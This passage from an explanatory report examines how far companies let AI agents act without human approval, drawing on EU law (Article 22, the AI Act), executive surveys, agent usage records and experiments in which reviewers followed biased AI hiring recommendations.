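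The EU's highest court went further in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's score for job applicants if recruiters nearly always follow it. Like Judge Lin in her order, the court focused on the step that settled the outcome rather than on who gave final approval.

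Under Article 22's exceptions, an employer may use a solely automated decision if the applicant explicitly consents, if another law allows it, or if the decision is necessary for entering into a contract with her. The 2018 guidelines suggest that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need automation to make a shortlist. That argument is weaker for 1,000 applications, which a recruiter could read in 50 hours. Where the employer relies on consent or necessity, the applicant can still give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with $500 in California.

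### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The EU AI Act will add duties that cover the whole system as well as individual decisions. It classifies AI as high-risk if companies use it to filter applications, evaluate candidates, decide on promotion or termination, or monitor workers' performance. A chatbot that answers questions about holiday entitlement would normally not be high-risk. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

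Vendors will have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust their output too much, and override or stop them. Employers must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Two-thirds of the managers in Resume Builder's survey who used AI to manage people had no formal training in its ethical use, and managers in Europe without such training would be a poor choice for this oversight.

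The Act doesn't require anyone to approve each rejection or promotion, so an employer could use exception review if trained staff monitor how the system performs and can step in. No rule sets a minimum review time per case, so one hasty approval wouldn't breach the Act by itself. But if a recruiter confirmed 950 rejections in ten minutes every week, that would be strong evidence that the employer hadn't given her the time or support to oversee the system, and Article 22 may already forbid those decisions.

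Employers will also have to tell applicants and workers when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and people who suffer a significant adverse effect can ask for an explanation of the AI's role. These requirements could matter more in practice than the oversight rules. Lawsuits over AI hiring tools have been rare so far, and experts suggest this is because many applicants don't know employers use them, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. Applicants in Europe can already ask for a person to reconsider some automated rejections, but they are unlikely to do so if they assume a person rejected them.

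## How much already runs without approval, and whether reviewers catch errors

In surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of companies that let AI act without approval ranges from 6% to more than half. The figures differ mostly because the surveys counted different things. One counted organizations that trust agents with an entire business process, while another counted managers whose AI tools can follow set rules without routine review.

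There is much less evidence on whether approval catches errors. Executives can report the mistakes they know about, but surveys rarely test the people who approve AI's work. In two experiments that did, people tended to follow biased recommendations.

### Where the headlines come from

The lowest figure comes from Harvard Business Review Analytic Services' *From the Edge to the Core*, which asked 603 members of the magazine's audience which statement best described their organization's trust in agents. Only 6% said their organization fully trusted agents to handle core business processes from end to end. The report's examples are "source-to-pay" (from finding a supplier to the final payment) and "hire to retire" (a worker's whole time at the company). Another 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, 39% with supervised uses or complex processes outside the core, and 8% not at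 all, while 4% didn't know.

A company whose agents pay matching invoices without approval would probably be in the 43%, because paying an invoice is only one step of source-to-pay. The 6% therefore doesn't show how many companies let agents act alone. About four in ten respondents worked at organizations that were still considering agents or had decided against them, so they were judging something their employer didn't use.

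Fortune's article on the survey, Lichtenberg's *HBR* (2025), says that 39% "restrict" agents to supervised or noncore work, which presents an attitude as a company rule. The low figure also suits Workato, one of the sponsors. In the report's opening statement, Workato's chief information officer argues that companies will come to trust agents through orchestration software, which Workato sells.

Tata Consultancy Services (TCS, 2026), an IT services firm, found that 10% of companies let agents execute decisions without human approval "across multiple functions or business areas". A company that allows this only in its IT department wouldn't count, so the share that allows it somewhere is probably higher. Gadgets Magazine's *Executives Like AI's Productivity Boost, but Few Trust It to Act* (2026) gives the sample as 1,333 senior leaders in 25 countries, but its summary leaves out the condition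 about multiple functions. TCS's headline replaces "approval" with "oversight", a broader term.

HFS Research, a research firm, surveyed 545 senior executives with Genpact, which sells services for running business processes with agents. Asked for the highest level of autonomy their companies were comfortable operating, about 63% chose assisted or supervised operation, 22% chose more autonomy, and 14% chose none. The resulting report, *Autonomy requires trust in AI*, is the source of the claim that nearly 80% of companies still keep agents in assisted or supervised modes. That figure includes the 14% who chose no autonomy, and it reflects what companies were comfortable with rather than how they currently use agents.

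The same survey asked companies to name the most advanced type of agent they had deployed or were developing. About 34% named systems that carry out business processes or coordinate work with little or no human involvement. That is more than the 22% who were comfortable with high autonomy, perhaps because some of these systems were still in development. Some companies may also require approval for agents that could work without it.

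The 42% figure for core workflows that agents run unsupervised is probably a mistake. It comes from *Bounded Autonomy*, a report by the software review site G2 on 303 interviews with business professionals. In its advice to software vendors, G2 writes that "only 42% let agents run core workflows unsupervised", but the report's findings don't include that result. In the findings, 42% is the share of respondents who thought autonomous agents were still several years away from core workflows, which is close to the opposite.

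G2 used AI to analyse the transcripts, and some of its other numbers are also inconsistent. For example, risk and liability are the main limit on autonomy for 54% of respondents in one passage and 66% in another. The broad pattern is more believable. For sensitive work, 77% said AI could assist but needed human approval, while 54% said that their general model was for people to review only exceptions.

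### How "over half" becomes 19%

The highest figure comes from a survey that the research firm Vanson Bourne conducted for the consulting firm Avanade. In August and September 2026, it interviewed 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 59% said their teams' chatbots and virtual agents could either follow set rules without a routine check or complete entire processes without anyone's approval. The share was 54% for generative AI tools that write text or code.

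Those two answers describe different levels of autonomy. An agent that issues refunds under $50 and sends the rest to a person acts within defined rules without routine review, but a person still reviews the exceptions. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* gives separate figures for generative AI. Across all markets, 19% said it completed defined processes from end to end without routine human approval, and 29% said their organizations required explicit approval before it acted. If the 54% combines both answers, about 35% of respondents described AI that follows set rules without routine review but doesn't finish whole processes alone.

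Some of the 19% may still have a person approve unusual cases, which "without routine approval" does not rule out. The total would also be higher if more of the respondents were in India, where 28% said generative AI completed processes without routine approval.

Avanade's figures also include older technology, such as robotic process automation (56%), which repeats fixed steps like copying figures from one system to another. Companies were running such programs without approval long before AI agents existed, so Help Net Security's opening claim that AI in large companies "has stopped waiting for permission" does not describe a change for all of the software counted. Respondents were describing their own teams, so the figures show what managers believe is happening.

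JumpCloud, which sells software for managing logins and devices, puts full autonomy at 26%. That term is hard to interpret without knowing how much work it covers, since it could describe one agent that resets passwords or a finance department run entirely by agents.

### How one company would count in each survey

Suppose a distributor of medical supplies has two agents. One resets employees' forgotten passwords without approval. The other drafts replies to customers, which staff check and send. With the same practices, the company's answers would place it among companies that let agents act without approval in one survey and among those that require approval in another.

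| Survey | Headline | Would the distributor count? |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | 6% fully trust agents | No, because resetting passwords is a routine task |
| TCS | 10% let agents act without approval | No, because only one department allows it |
| HFS Research with Genpact | Nearly 80% assisted or supervised | It depends on what the executive is comfortable with |
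| Avanade | Over half act without routine review | Yes, because the password agent follows set rules without review |

A typical large company may resemble this distributor. If so, most companies let AI do something without approval, but few let it run anything important alone.

Genpact's study suggests that AI can lead many decisions while people still check most of them. Mills's *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* reports that the study surveyed 2,005 executives in 17 industries, 79% of whom said they had agents in production. StartupCafe's *79% dintre companii folosesc deja agenți AI în activitatea curentă* reports that AI leads or fully handles 40% of decision processes, more than twice the share a year earlier, but that people still decide or check in at least 87% of cases. If both figures describe the same decisions, AI handles at most 13% with no person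 involved. People would then still be involved in most of the 40%, so that figure alone doesn't show that approval is disappearing.

### What usage records add

Executives' estimates may be wrong, so records of what agents do are useful even when they come from a single provider. In a 2026 study, Anthropic examined its customers' tool calls and how users' habits change in Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let the agent take every action without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users.

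Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and instead let the agent work, interrupting it when something looks wrong.

Letting an agent run and stopping it if something goes wrong suits programming better than most of the workflows in executive surveys. A programmer can usually restore yesterday's version of a file, so stopping the agent a few minutes late does little harm, but a treasurer who stops an agent a few minutes after it has paid a fraudster may not get the money back. An executive at a financial services firm told HFS Research that hesitation begins when a system may do something that "can't be quietly reversed".

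Users also chose for themselves how much to approve. A payments clerk usually can't turn approval off when she finds the agent reliable, so her company's records might show no such shift even if she trusted the agent as much as those users did. She might approve payments faster instead, but a log that records only the approval wouldn't show the change.

### Companies expect agents sooner than they expect to be ready

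Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* surveyed 3,235 leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. According to Mint's *Must shift AI from adoption to transformation*, 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature model for governing them. These figures overstate the gap, because a company that plans to deploy agents in 18 months doesn't need mature rules for them today. They also don't show whether the planned agents will need approval.

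A study by the IT services firm Kyndryl found a similar gap over a shorter period. IANS's *Nearly 25 pc Indian firms feel workforce ready for AI* reports that 84% of Indian organizations in the study expected agents to make material decisions within 12 months, while 28% fully trusted autonomous AI without human oversight. Many organizations therefore expect agents to make decisions that they don't fully trust them to make alone, which is a good reason to keep human approval.

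Few respondents in two surveys said they were fully ready for AI agents. In a Harvard Business Review Analytic Services survey, 12% said their risk and governance controls were fully ready to support agents in core processes. In an IBM survey of 2,000 technology chiefs, 11% said they were completely prepared for the scale of agent deployment, and two-thirds said they had to take responsibility for AI systems they couldn't realistically supervise, according to ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*.

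Approving a project is also different from approving an agent's actions. In a February 2026 survey of 500 leaders in the US technology industry, EY (2026) found that 52% of department-level AI initiatives ran without formal approval or oversight. A sales team could start using an agent without telling the IT department and still check every email it writes. A committee could also approve an agent whose work nobody checks afterwards.

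### Whether reviewers can question what they approve

HFS Research's *Humans at the Helm of AI* argues that much human approval provides little real oversight. HFS worked with Altimetrik, which sells engineering services for AI, to survey 505 senior executives at large companies. According to the report's summary, 53% name human-in-the-loop as their primary governance mechanism, while only 18% can question the reasoning behind what they are approving.

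Both figures are weaker than the summary suggests. The survey asked for the top three ways companies build trust in AI, so some of the 53% may rank human review third. The 18% comes from executives describing how well "leaders and teams" understood AI decisions, not from testing the people who approve them. Another 26% said leaders and teams received explanations but relied heavily on experts to interpret them, and reviewers with that help may still be able to challenge a decision.

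Reviewers don't always need to understand the AI's reasoning, either. A clerk can compare an invoice with the delivery note and see that ten chairs are missing without knowing how the agent missed them. A recruiter has no similar record to check an applicant's score against. If she can't find out why the software gave one applicant 62 and another 81, she has to judge both applications from scratch or accept the scores. The 18% is therefore much more worrying for hiring than for payments.

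Companies in the survey also reported what happens when AI and people disagree. Human judgement prevailed at 26% of companies, joint reviews decided at 30%, and the outcome depended on the function or process at 29%. At 14%, the AI's recommendation often carried more weight. HFS concludes that three-quarters of companies have no documented answer, but the survey had no question about documentation. A joint review may be a written procedure in which two managers decide.

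The answers about training support HFS's argument better. At 79% of companies, the average employee got less than ten hours of AI training a year. Someone with so little training may not know which mistakes to look for, although an experienced accountant may need less training to spot a bad payment than to write a good prompt.

Some data executives seem willing to approve decisions they can't examine. In a Harris Poll survey of 800 senior executives for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, 86% relied on agents for daily workflows (Dayanand, 2025, *Most data chiefs don't trust AI calls but rely on them anyway*). Gulf News' *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?* reports that 72% would approve critical decisions by agents even when they couldn't review the reasoning. Only 19% always required AI to "show its work" first.

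The articles describe the 72% in different ways. Gulf News also uses it for executives who don't insist on explainability, though some of them may check decisions in other ways, such as comparing a sales forecast with last year's figures. In the subheading of Dayanand's article, 72% "approve" unexplained decisions, which implies that they already do so rather than that they would be willing to. Even on the mildest reading, many of these executives would sign off without knowing why the agent made its choice. Yet only 11% thought agents were ready for sensitive areas such as compliance and hiring.

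In Avanade's survey, 45% of managers also believed their staff used AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability, according to Help Net Security. The figure covers any use of AI, including notes that never leave the team, so it doesn't measure how often approvers sign off without checking. It does suggest that staff may review very little even where company policy requires it.

### Errors, near misses and who was watching

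In EY's August 2026 survey of organizations that use agents, 99% reported an issue or a near miss. The definition was probably broad, and the figure doesn't show how often errors were caught in time. If an agent prepares a $90,000 payment to the wrong supplier and a treasurer stops it, that is a near miss and the approval step has worked, but if the money goes out, the approval step has failed or didn't exist.

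In Ivanti's survey of IT professionals, most of those who had seen AI produce false output said their teams caught it in time. But respondents could only report errors that someone had noticed, so a team that caught three obvious mistakes and missed 20 subtle ones would appear to have caught every mistake.

EY also found that 62% of organizations had capable human judgement covering most or all of their agents, but only 23% had it covering every agent. The risk depends on which agents are left out. A company with 40 agents could cover 36 and be quite safe if the other four only summarize meetings. If one of those four can change suppliers' bank details, the most expensive mistake could still happen.

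### Two experiments on biased recommendations

Experiments can measure whether reviewers catch biased recommendations, which surveys can't, because the researchers know which recommendations are biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), a study led from the University of Washington, Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people in the US to choose job applicants to interview across 16 occupations. Each participant saw a job description and five applicants, and had to pick three. Two applicants were white men, two were equally qualified Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was an unqualified applicant included to disguise the study's purpose.

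The participants made some choices alone and others with recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers gave the AI either no racial preference, a preference about as strong as that of real AI models, or a severe one. Without AI, or with neutral AI, people chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the AI favoured a group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time when the AI's preference was severe.

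The participants' preference followed the AI's in either direction, so they hadn't simply brought the bias with them. Some people were susceptible to the AI's influence even if they thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job, but much of the AI's influence remained.

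The bias was hard to catch partly because no single recommendation was clearly wrong. If two applicants are equally qualified, either is a reasonable choice, so the bias appears only over many choices. Checking an invoice is easier because one document can prove the agent wrong. The participants were also online volunteers who wouldn't have to work with the people they chose, so professional recruiters might have been more careful.

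*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system, which they were free to overrule. Some used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one that the researchers had designed to be fair.

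In this experiment, the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI system as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. The fair system led to less gender bias in the final decisions, although the professionals' own biases still affected them.

In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the study found that they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation. A recruiter who thinks her employer wants quick decisions may not think she should correct a skewed shortlist. Training her to recognize bias would do little if she believes overruling the software will count against her.

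Both experiments undermine human approval of staff decisions, the area where executives most want to keep it. These decisions topped Zapier's "never" list, and they are also where a reviewer has the least chance of noticing a mistake from a single case. Europe's legal tests of whether a reviewer has the authority and information to change a decision would not catch this problem, because participants in both experiments had full authority and still tended to follow the AI. The experiments don't show that approval fails everywhere, since they tested discrimination, which is unusually hard to see in one case, and neither involved payments, contracts or access rights.

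### Harm and complaints about too much oversight

In Zapier's July 2026 survey of 518 executives, 38% said unreviewed AI had harmed their company. Surprisingly, 49% of that group thought their company had too much oversight, compared with 9% of the others.

If all 518 answered both questions, about 197 had seen harm and 96 of them complained, compared with 29 of the other 321. More than three-quarters of the complaints therefore came from companies that AI had harmed. The usual margin of error on the 40-point gap is about eight points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even allowing for the problems of online panels.

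The simplest explanation is that companies tightened their rules after agents caused harm. Suppose an agent orders 3,000 air filters that nobody needs, and the company responds by making a manager approve every purchase, including a $12 box of pens. An executive there could truthfully report both harm and too much oversight. The complaint would be that the rule covers purchases that don't need approval, and the company could reasonably relax it for pens while keeping it for filters.

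Heavy use of AI could also produce both answers. A company with 60 agents has more chances to suffer harm than one with two, and its managers face more requests for approval, even if neither causes the other. Comparing companies with similar numbers of agents would test this.

The executives may instead have seen approval fail. If managers approve 200 actions a day and the harmful one goes through a route that nobody reviews, approval looks like extra work with no benefit. Or the dislike of oversight may have come first and led staff to skip reviews that would have prevented the harm. This is the most worrying possibility, because relaxing the rules would reward the behaviour that caused the problem.

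Some of the gap could also come from people who tend to agree with whatever a survey suggests, since they would report both harm and excessive oversight more often than careful respondents. If the complaints began after the harm, tighter rules are the likely cause, but the published results don't include the order of events. A company would need to know which steps its own staff find excessive, and whether those steps have ever stopped anything, before it could use the 49% as a reason to cut approval.

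### What evidence would justify less approval

IDC's criteria for relaxing approval in customer service are based on how many cases AI resolves, while those for finance and legal work are based largely on how rarely staff change an agent's results.

The finance and legal criteria depend on reviewers noticing mistakes, and the experiments cast doubt on whether they do. In IDC's invoice example, staff changed 15 of an agent's 1,240 decisions and left 98.8% alone. If every change corrected a real error, the total number of errors is 15 divided by the share of errors that reviewers catch.

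| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Errors in 1,240 decisions | Errors that nobody caught |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | About 17 | About 2 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 |
| 10% | 150 | 135 |

The agent's record is 98.8% in every row. Lazy reviewers make the record look better, since an agent whose reviewers never change anything has a perfect one. A company that relaxed approval based on this record alone would give the most freedom to the agents that people had checked least.

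A company can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some. Suppose it adds 50 false invoices to the queue over three months and blocks their payment. If reviewers catch 45, their catch rate is about 90%, with a margin of roughly eight points, and the company can put some trust in the agent's record. If they catch 25, the company should fix its reviews before it gives the agent more authority. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, such as a changed bank account, because reviewers who catch obvious errors may still miss subtle ones.

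Customer service teams can rely more on later events to reveal errors. If a customer comes back three days later about the same refund, the company learns that the first answer failed, whether or not anyone reviewed it. Incident response teams can also check their decisions afterwards, because an investigation can usually establish whether a laptop they isolated was infected.

Hiring gives the weakest evidence, because the company never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. If recruiters rarely changed the software's recommendations, that would be little evidence that the recommendations were sound, because participants in the experiments followed the AI closely. A better test would be to have recruiters choose from a sample of applications before seeing any recommendations, then compare their choices with the software's. People in the University of Washington study chose fairly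 when they worked without AI, so a large difference between the two sets of choices would be a reason to examine the software before considering whether to relax approval.
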